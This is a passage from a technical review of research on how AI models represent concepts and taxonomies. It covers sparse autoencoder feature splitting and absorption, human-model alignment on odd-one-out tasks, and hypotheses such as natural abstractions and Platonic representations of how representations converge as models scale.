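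Comparing scores between models is also difficult because distortion depends on vector length. Halving the length of every vector leaves the clusters unchanged but cuts the distortion to a quarter. Unless the researchers first put all vectors on a common scale, part of the difference between models' scores comes from vector length. In their table of 13 instruction-tuned models, four Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters score between 2.26 and 2.47, while two Llama models with 8 billion parameters score 1.32 and 1.35. Differences in vector length between the families could produce this gap. Across the 13 models, the score had no significant relation to performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = −0.20).

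Other research suggests that human categories are efficient when the measure reflects their purpose. In the original information bottleneck method, from which Shani and colleagues adapted their score, a good grouping uses few bits while preserving information about something outside the grouping, such as the shade a speaker has in mind when using a colour word. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to the best possible trade-off between the two, as do names for containers and animals. Colour terms elicited from language models also come close. Shani and colleagues had no such outside quantity for their items, so they used the spread of the model's vectors instead.

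A fairer test would score the k-means clusters and the human categories in a space built from people's similarity judgements. If k-means still scored better, the apparent inefficiency would come from the method rather than from a difference between people and models.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu and colleagues gave models a description instead of a word and asked for the word it describes. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, then a new description, such as "a flightless black and white seabird", followed by an arrow. The researchers checked whether the model answered "penguin" and took its activation at the arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the vector for the concept. The model has to work out the concept before naming it, so this vector should contain more of the concept's meaning than an input vector does.

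The items are 1,854 everyday objects from the THINGS database. Llama 3 70B named 79.5% of the objects correctly with one solved example and 89.5% with 24. Across models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size (rank correlation 0.915). A wrong example in the prompt misled Llama 3 8B more easily than Llama 3 70B.

Better models also arranged the concepts more like one another. The researchers computed the similarity between every pair of concepts in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. Models that named more than 70% of objects correctly resembled one another, while those below 50% differed in various ways. Models that more closely resembled Llama 3 70B also tended to do better on a set of language and reasoning tests (rank correlation 0.83).

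The reference for that last result is itself a large model, so the correlation shows that better models resemble Llama 3 70B, not that they become more like people. It also doesn't isolate size. Xu and colleagues combined parameters and training data into one measure of complexity, and about half of the models are saved checkpoints from three training runs at around 7 billion parameters. Using human similarity judgements as the reference would test directly whether models converge on human concepts. (Whether such convergence will continue is a question for a later section.)

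Xu and colleagues compared concepts with human data, but only for Llama 3 70B. They compared this model with FastText, a set of word vectors similar to word2vec, and with vectors for separate word senses that also draw on WordNet.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Word-sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 999 word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
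| Category of 962 objects | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Llama 3 70B also beat BERT on the word pairs, where BERT scored 0.58, so the advantage Shani and colleagues found for BERT did not appear here.

Llama has an advantage in this comparison because it received a definition of each object, while the other methods received only the name. Definitions often include the category, such as "seabird" for the penguin, which makes it easier to classify the penguin as an animal. The words carry much of the information even without their order, since Llama 3 70B still named 77.5% of the objects when the researchers shuffled the words in the descriptions. Averaging the FastText vectors of all the words in a definition would be a fairer baseline.

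Another test is closer to typicality because it uses graded judgements within a category. People had rated items in 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals for size or danger and clothing for age. Xu and colleagues showed the model two extreme cases, such as an ant and a whale for size, and asked it to rate each animal. They then measured how far each other animal's vector lay along the line from the ant's vector to the whale's. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

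This is far above the typicality correlations that Shani and colleagues found, even though both studies include Llama 3 70B. The prompt specifies which feature matters, and the vector is taken just before the model gives its rating, so the method is close to asking the model for its answer. Typicality is also vaguer than size, so the two numbers don't measure the same ability.

### Odd-one-out judgements and vision models

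In the odd-one-out test, people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone picks the candelabra, but people disagree when given a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreement, even a perfect predictor would match individual choices only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For a model, the two objects with the most similar vectors form a pair, and the remaining object is the odd one out.

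Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a wide range of vision models in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using images of the THINGS objects. They found no relation between a model's number of parameters and its agreement with people. Agreement was only weakly correlated (0.10) with image-recognition accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

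Changing a network's training objective changed its score substantially, while changing its architecture made little difference. Models trained on images paired with text, or on datasets larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed better with people. These comparisons are cleaner than most between language models because the researchers could vary the objective or the architecture while keeping other training choices fixed.

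They also fitted a linear map to some of the human choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. This improved agreement considerably, to between 60% and 61.5% for all the models trained on image–text pairs or on the largest labelled collection. Agreement was similar across image–text collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubt that more data of the same kind would close the remaining gap.

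Some of the same researchers later used such a map to retrain vision models (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in Nature in 2025). They started from SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and a linear map raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. The unadjusted Llama 3 70B, more than a hundred times larger, scored 52.4% from text. A simple adjustment to how one reads the vectors can therefore matter more than a very large difference in size, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

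The researchers had the adjusted SigLIP judge millions of image triplets and fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its judgements. They then compared these models' choices with new ones made by 473 people at three levels of the hierarchy. At the first level, the three objects come from broadly different categories. At the second, all three come from the same category, and at the third, two come from one category and one from another. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

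| Level | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before fine-tuning, the models were weakest on the broadest distinctions, where one image classifier performed close to chance. Nava and Wyart's theory predicts the opposite for text. The training objective can explain this difference. A language model can learn broad groups from the contexts that words share, but an image classifier is trained only to give the correct label a high probability, and the penalty is the same whether it mistakes a dog for a wolf or a teapot. Any broad grouping it learns has to come from the images. In one such classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Fine-tuning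 moved them towards the other animals.

Most of the fine-tuned models were the same size, so the gains come from training, not from added parameters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models that handle both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models but remained well below the fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty about broadly different objects and the time people took to decide was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning, and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

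### Asking models for their ratings

No one seems to have repeated Shani and colleagues' tests on newer models yet, but two studies from 2026 asked models for related judgements instead of measuring their vectors. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) covers 64 general statements like "birds lay eggs". The models rated how likely a member of the category is to have the feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Both ratings are relevant to typicality, since people tend to find an item typical if it has features that are common in its category and rare outside it.

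The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the better models, scored 0.78 and 0.77. In Shani and colleagues' tests, the input vectors of the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had typicality correlations of only 0.04 to 0.11. The tasks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that models encode more about how features and categories are related than raw cosine similarity captures.

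Asking models about concepts doesn't always produce human-like answers, though. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models rated how strongly they relate 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions of meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87 set by how consistent people are. When the models came up with a word's properties themselves, the best correlation was about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. Models can therefore agree with people about a property named in the question but still be unlikely to think of the same properties unprompted.

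The ratings in that study improved with model size, then levelled off below the human ceiling. The curve is approximate because the sizes of the closed models are outside estimates and the 21 models differ in training as well as size.

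## Splitting of concepts in sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods so far start from a list of concepts, such as WordNet's nouns or 135 emotion words, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can then look through the dictionary to see what the model represents, including concepts they wouldn't have thought to test. The tool is least reliable for concepts that form a hierarchy. As the dictionary grows, broad concepts split into narrow ones or stop covering some of their cases, even though the model hasn't changed.

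### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are a poor guide to a model's concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once.

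A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation x, it first computes how active each entry of its dictionary is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The weights wᵢ read entry i from the activation, and ReLU turns negative results into 0, so most entries are off. The network then rebuilds the activation from the directions dᵢ of the active entries:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Researchers call these entries features. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the offsets b and cᵢ to minimise

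loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The other term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k most active features.

Sparse autoencoders rely on a form of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions: each concept is a single direction, the directions add together, and only a few are active at a time. Circular concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit these assumptions.

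Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They could steer the model with single features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Each study varied the dictionary size and kept its model fixed.

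### Why nested concepts cause trouble

In a small dictionary, one feature might cover all punctuation marks. A larger dictionary may have separate features for periods, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues first described. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but with fewer active features.

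Splitting has two possible explanations. The narrow features may be the model's real units, which a small dictionary has to merge for lack of room. Or the real units may be more general, and a large dictionary combines them into narrow features because that lowers the sparsity penalty. Either way, the large dictionary contains more narrow features, so their number is weak evidence about how finely the model itself divides a category.

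Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature survives, but it stays off in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and proved that the sparsity penalty can cause it.

Their example is the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and everything else about "short" by a direction q, where both have length 1 and are perpendicular. An ordinary S-word like "snake" then has the activation s (ignoring its other properties), and "short" has s + q. Two features can rebuild both words perfectly in either of these ways:

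| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" feature | q | s + q |
| Weights that read "starts with S" | s | s − q |
| Active on "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | both | "short" only |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1 |

With absorption, the "starts with S" feature is off for "short" because (s − q) · (s + q) = 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" feature now supplies s as well, so the reconstruction error is still zero. Training favours absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty.

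The proof lets the direction of the "short" feature grow longer as it takes on the extra component. If every direction must have length 1, as in Bricken and colleagues' version, the feature's activity has to rise to √2 instead. Absorption then lowers the total activity on "short" from 2 to 1.41, rather than to 1. In versions that keep only the k most active features, absorption frees a place for another feature.

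The trick depends on nesting, because if "short" sometimes occurred without "starts with S", a direction of s + q would wrongly add s in those cases. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). In that experiment the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so full absorption would reduce the average penalty for the two from 0.30 to 0.25. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent's feature had an activity of 0.67 rather than 1 when both were present.

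Taxonomies meet this condition by definition, since every bird is an animal. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for "bird" is the sum of the vector for "animal" and a perpendicular part, as in s + q. A dictionary could therefore have an "animal" feature that is off for birds, even though the model represents birds as animals. The saving is proportional to how often the child concept occurs, so the gaps should appear first for common examples.

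### Gaps in dictionaries for real models

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found absorption in every one. They tested on spelling because the right answers are clear. Their reference was the direction of a linear probe trained to identify a word's first letter, and no dictionary feature classified words as well as the probe.

One dictionary with about 16,000 features had a "starts with S" feature that worked well overall, with an F1 of 0.81, but was inactive for the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for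 the correct letter, but had little effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature. The model was therefore using the absorbed "starts with S" component to spell the word.

To measure absorption, the researchers counted words that the probe classified correctly even though every feature for the letter was off and a single other feature carried the information. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. This method probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features carry the information together. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17, where attention has already copied the letter to the position of the answer.

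Chanin and colleagues found that splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries. They counted a split whenever adding another feature to a classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had separate features for capital and small letters. They don't consider such splits a problem, as long as the parts are easy to find.

Later work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same spelling test, although spelling isn't a taxonomy of meaning. Bussmann and colleagues give an example based more on meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature didn't respond to Lily or Sue, which had features of their own. A similar check with WordNet would show how many bird names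 don't activate a dictionary's "animal" feature.

Broad categories can also appear in the arrangement of narrow features. Li and colleagues grouped 16,000 features of Gemma 2 2B by how often they were active in the same stretch of text. With two groups, code and mathematics separated from ordinary English. With three, the English features mostly split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific texts. Features in the same group also had far more similar directions than chance would produce. These results fit Nava and Wyart's account, although the groups are topics rather than kinds of things.

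### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian matryoshka dolls. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation on their own. So do the first 6,144, which include the first 2,048, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. (The full loss also has a small term that keeps features from going unused.) Suppose the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for Lily is not. If absorption turned the broad feature off for Lily, the smallest dictionary would have no feature to represent Lily as female, and its error would rise.

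On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, absorption was 0.49 in a standard dictionary and 0.05 in a nested one. The nested dictionary needed one feature per first letter, while the standard one needed three. But the nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all measures as they grew, while the other designs often got worse.

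*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each broad feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 narrow features in a space of four or eight dimensions. The autoencoder uses this dictionary only when the broad feature is active, and then selects one narrow feature from it. This design follows Park and colleagues' geometry and saves computation, since most of the small dictionaries are inactive at any moment.

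The researchers trained this design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. It had less absorption than a standard dictionary, and absorption rose more slowly as the number of broad features grew. Reconstruction also improved considerably, but part of the gain must come from the many extra features. The links between levels are looser than those in a taxonomy. A broad feature for marriage has narrow features for engagement and divorce, although a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. Another for the San Francisco Bay Area has a narrow feature for Stanford, which is a part of the area, not a kind of it.

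*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the network chooses features. It uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one feature at a time. The algorithm takes the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, then finds the best match to the remainder. Once it has subtracted "animal", the remainder is perpendicular to "animal", so the next choice depends on what distinguishes this animal from others.

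Matching pursuit was compared with standard and nested dictionaries on artificial data containing 20 known concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Standard dictionaries absorbed parents into their children. The nested dictionary kept the levels apart but distorted the similarities between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarities, unless siblings were very similar. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other designs with the same number of active features.

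Absorption can still occur when features are chosen in this order. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), the part specific to birds is (0, 1), and a robin's activation is (1, 0.8). If the dictionary also contained the merged direction (0.71, 0.71), the robin would match that direction more strongly (1.27) than "animal" (1), and the algorithm would choose the merged feature first. The method therefore still depends on training to find separate directions. Training found them on artificial data that fit the method's assumptions, but Costa and colleagues describe their results on language as preliminary.

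### Dictionary size and model size

These experiments don't show what happens when the language model grows. In this literature, "scaling" usually means training a larger dictionary on the same model, and even "model size" in Muchane and colleagues' paper refers to the dictionary.

Model width and dictionary size are easy to confuse because they often grow together. If researchers always use eight features per coordinate, a model of width 2,048 gets a dictionary of about 16,000 features, and one of width 8,192 gets about 65,000. Chanin and colleagues compared dictionaries of these two sizes on a single model and found more absorption in the larger ones. The wider model could therefore seem to have a more fragmented hierarchy even if both models represented the same concepts equally well. Using the same dictionary size for both creates the opposite problem, since a wider model may represent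 more concepts than the dictionary has room for.

The amount of training data and the size of the dictionary can also affect the results. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), absorption was lowest in the dictionaries trained on the least data, so better-trained dictionaries can look worse. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests dictionary size as one possible reason why relatively few features passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B. If 500 features pass, for example, that is 3% of a dictionary of 16,000 but less than 1% of one with 65,000. Splitting could also contribute, because it spreads one concept over several features and leaves each with a weaker signal.

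Absorption occurs in models of different sizes. Chanin and colleagues found it in Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) presents a method that reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. But these models come from different developers, and the researchers weren't trying to measure how absorption changes with size.

The most direct evidence on model size concerns reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, found that with a fixed number of active features, a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error. Larger models may represent more concepts, or their wider activations may just contain more to reconstruct. Even if there are more concepts, this result doesn't show whether they are finer levels of a taxonomy. Comparable measurements of splitting and absorption across model sizes are hard to find.

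The co-occurrence theory predicts that larger models have finer levels in their concept hierarchies. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries of several sizes on each of the Pythia models, with the same settings throughout. A dictionary can't usefully split "bird" into songbirds and wading birds if the model's activations don't separate them. Once a dictionary has captured the distinctions in a model's activations, extra features would stop improving reconstruction on new text. If the theory is right, this should happen at a larger dictionary size for larger models. Nested dictionaries would suit this test best because their broad features remain more stable as the dictionary grows.

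### Features shared across languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares models of different sizes on language rather than taxonomy. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Haiku uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, then translates the result into the language of the question. A feature for largeness that covers "large" in several languages is in a sense the parent of those words, so more sharing means more use of broad concepts.

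The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing* describes how these transcoders approximate the output of a model's multilayer perceptrons with a more interpretable component. The researchers compared paragraphs with their translations and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 40 of them are the same, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. The researchers used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

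The larger model's advantage was especially clear for English and Chinese. Shared spelling is unlikely to explain this, because English and Chinese, unlike English and French, have almost no written forms in common.

The design of the dictionary could account for some of the difference. Muchane and colleagues found that standard dictionaries often have separate features for the same thing in different languages, such as an English and a French period, even when the model doesn't separate them. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features on the last token. On average, English and French had 3.1 of the eight in common under the standard dictionary and 3.8 under the hierarchical one, although the model was the same. By Anthropic's measure of overlap, that is a rise from 24% to 31%. Changing the dictionary can therefore make a model look more multilingual,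 but the effect here was much smaller than a doubling.

Differences in training data are a more serious alternative explanation. Anthropic compared only two models and hasn't published their sizes, and the larger one may have trained on more French and Chinese text. Training data could also explain Shani and colleagues' results for languages other than English.

Models don't need to be very large, or trained on English, to share features across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features for number, gender and tense that work across many languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Removing only these shared features reduced a classifier's performance to near chance in every language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures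 of languages and found the same kind of shared features even when the mixture contained no English.

The co-occurrence theory doesn't obviously predict such sharing, because a word and its translation rarely appear close together in text. A model probably has to learn that they are used in similar ways, which may take more capacity, more data or both. To separate the effects of capacity and data, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same multilingual text, which rules out the English-trained Pythia models.

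## Forecasts of whether larger models will be easier to interpret

Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than the systems researchers will eventually have to interpret, so conclusions about those systems depend on a forecast. Chris Olah expects concepts to become clearer as models improve, then stranger once models surpass people. John Wentworth expects different learners to settle on the same concepts, including the ones people use. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they grow, whatever kind of data they train on. So far, better models do seem to group things more similarly, at least broadly. But people understood the units of larger vision models no better than those of smaller ones.

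### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected interpretability to change as models get stronger. In his view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, models can represent the real concepts, so interpretability rises again until about human level. Beyond that point, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

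A weak model might have a category like "small thing on a branch" where a stronger one has "bird". A far stronger model might divide birds into groups that no biologist has used. As models get stronger, their agreement with WordNet could therefore level off or fall even while their taxonomies keep getting more accurate.

Olah's evidence came from image classifiers, where InceptionV1 had clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has about 7 million parameters, compared with about 60 million for AlexNet. The example suggests that more accurate models are easier to interpret, but not that larger ones are.

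In the comments on the post, Olah called Hubinger's account "pretty accurate" and added that people could still learn alien concepts, though with more and more effort. Hubinger doubts that the final decline is inevitable, because it depends on people interpreting models unaided, and with AI assistance they might keep up. Daniel Filan objected that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand each other's concepts easily, yet neuroscientists can't recover those concepts from a brain's wiring.

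The rising part of the curve would be doubtful if models improved a lot while still below human level, but people found their concepts no clearer. The falling part would be wrong if people could learn a superhuman system's concepts as easily as those of a human-level one. Both tests require defining "human level", which is hard for systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

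### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in a series of online posts from about 2020. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't matter at a distance. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas affect things far away, but the positions of its individual molecules have almost no effect. The hypothesis is that summaries like temperature and pressure are much smaller than the systems they describe, that a wide range of learners discover the same ones, and that everyday human concepts are among them.

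Later work by Wentworth and David Lorell gives a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose one can tell whether an animal is a bird from its beak alone, and also from its feet alone. Suppose too that a model has an internal variable M that explains the whole correlation between beaks and feet, so that for a known M, the beak reveals nothing more about the feet. Then M must determine whether the animal is a bird:

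bird = f(beak) = g(feet), and beak and feet are independent given M, so bird is a function of M

If M didn't determine the answer, the beak would determine it and so give information about the feet, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for any model that explains the correlation, whatever its architecture. Real categories meet the conditions only approximately (a platypus has a bill but isn't a bird). Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions of the result.

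The same reasoning applies to a hierarchy. A model that represents only "animal" can't account for why beaks go with certain feet, so it needs a finer category. Independently trained models should therefore agree on the levels at which several observable features occur together, and agree less on vague groupings such as WordNet's intermediate categories for artefacts. Small models may lack a category because they don't capture all the correlations.

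The theorem can't be false, so evidence against the hypothesis must concern how the theorem applies to the world. The hypothesis would be less plausible if highly capable models had nothing corresponding to ordinary categories such as "bird", or if equally capable models relied on incompatible categories. Even if the hypothesis is right, M could determine "bird" through a complicated function that no linear probe can read, in which case Filan's objection would still apply.

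### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows.

To measure agreement between two models, the researchers give both the same n items and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

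score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If three of an item's ten neighbours are the same in both models, that item scores 0.3. Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave a vision model images from Wikipedia and a language model their captions. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision model. But the scores reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance for 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

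They give three reasons to expect convergence with scale:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description. Consider a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two vectors is

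f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

These are probabilities of the underlying events, so a model of images and a model of text arrive at the same inner products. The ratio inside the logarithm also underlies Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence matrix. For "bird" and "animal", the logarithm is 0.59, close to the matrix entry of 0.57. In this idealised world, image and text models would learn the same taxonomy. Huh and colleagues found a real example with colours, where similarities computed from which colours occur together in images resembled those in language models and in human perception.

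Huh and colleagues expect image and language models to agree only to the extent that images and text share information. Real captions leave out most of an image, and no image can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more alike for reasons unrelated to reality. Their hypothesis would be doubtful if models kept improving, on data with plenty of shared information, without becoming more alike.

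### Agreement after correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of agreement rise with model size even between unrelated models. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. It therefore depends on how large the similarities are, whereas the neighbour score uses only their order.

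Wider models have a higher CKA by chance. For two models whose activations on n items are pure noise of width d, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance CKA is lower, but it can still rise with width. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem because its chance level depends only on k and n.

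Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers and therefore more chances of a high score. This effect grows slowly with the number of pairs. Gröger and colleagues derive a bound on it that increases by only about 15% when the number of pairs goes from 300 to 2,000.

To correct for both effects, they shuffle which caption belongs to which image and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and compute

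calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to 0. For example, a wide model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets 0.20. So does a narrower model with a score of 0.44 and a threshold of 0.30. The difference between their original scores disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models, with about 0.6 to 65 billion parameters, and 17 vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

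A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the calibration itself may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the best match and the highest chance level can come from different layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a highest chance level of 0.10, while a larger model has a best score of 0.50 and a highest chance level of 0.30, from a different layer. With these chance levels as thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the larger model now looks less similar. In the first generation of Llama models, with four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibration didn't reverse the trend when Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last. It is therefore still unclear whether larger models also converge on distances.

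Two models can also have a low CKA even when their taxonomies are identical. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues show that two training objectives can produce the same order of distances but different values. One might place two pairs of items at squared distances of 1 and 2, and the other at 1.26 and 1.73. CKA falls even though every item keeps the same neighbours. Several of their theory's predictions failed on real networks, so this may not explain the differences between actual models.

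### How fine the agreement is

The neighbour score survives calibration, but what it measures depends on the number of items. An owl's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 varied images might include any bird, because there are few owls, while among millions they could all be owls in the same pose. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items to 15 million, and the score between a vision model and a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve items. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of 1 million and 15 million items.

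When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, so that it always covered 1% of the items, the score stayed stable. At this coarse scale, better language models still agreed more with the vision model on a collection of a million pairs. The trend disappeared when the neighbourhood was limited to ten items on the same collection. The evidence for convergence between images and text therefore concerns broad groups. Nava and Wyart's theory predicts that larger models also add finer groups, but Koepke and colleagues found no sign that such groups match between images and text.

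Their test on ImageNet photographs is less clear. They compared the order of distances in a vision model with the order in 12 language models given long generated descriptions of the same photographs. Agreement on distances within a single class reached 77–85% of the level between two vision models, and agreement on distances between class averages reached about 84%. If fine structure were the main source of disagreement, the within-class figure should be clearly lower. Agreement was much lower, at 51–58%, only for the ordering of all the photographs together.

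Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in total. It didn't continue on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For models stronger than Llama 3 70B on at least one test, the old trend line predicted agreement with vision less accurately than the new models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. A break in the trend would count against the Platonic hypothesis, but Wikipedia's short captions may limit how much agreement is possible. The researchers also left the vision models unchanged, so they didn't test what happens when both kinds of model improve.

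### Agreement among language models

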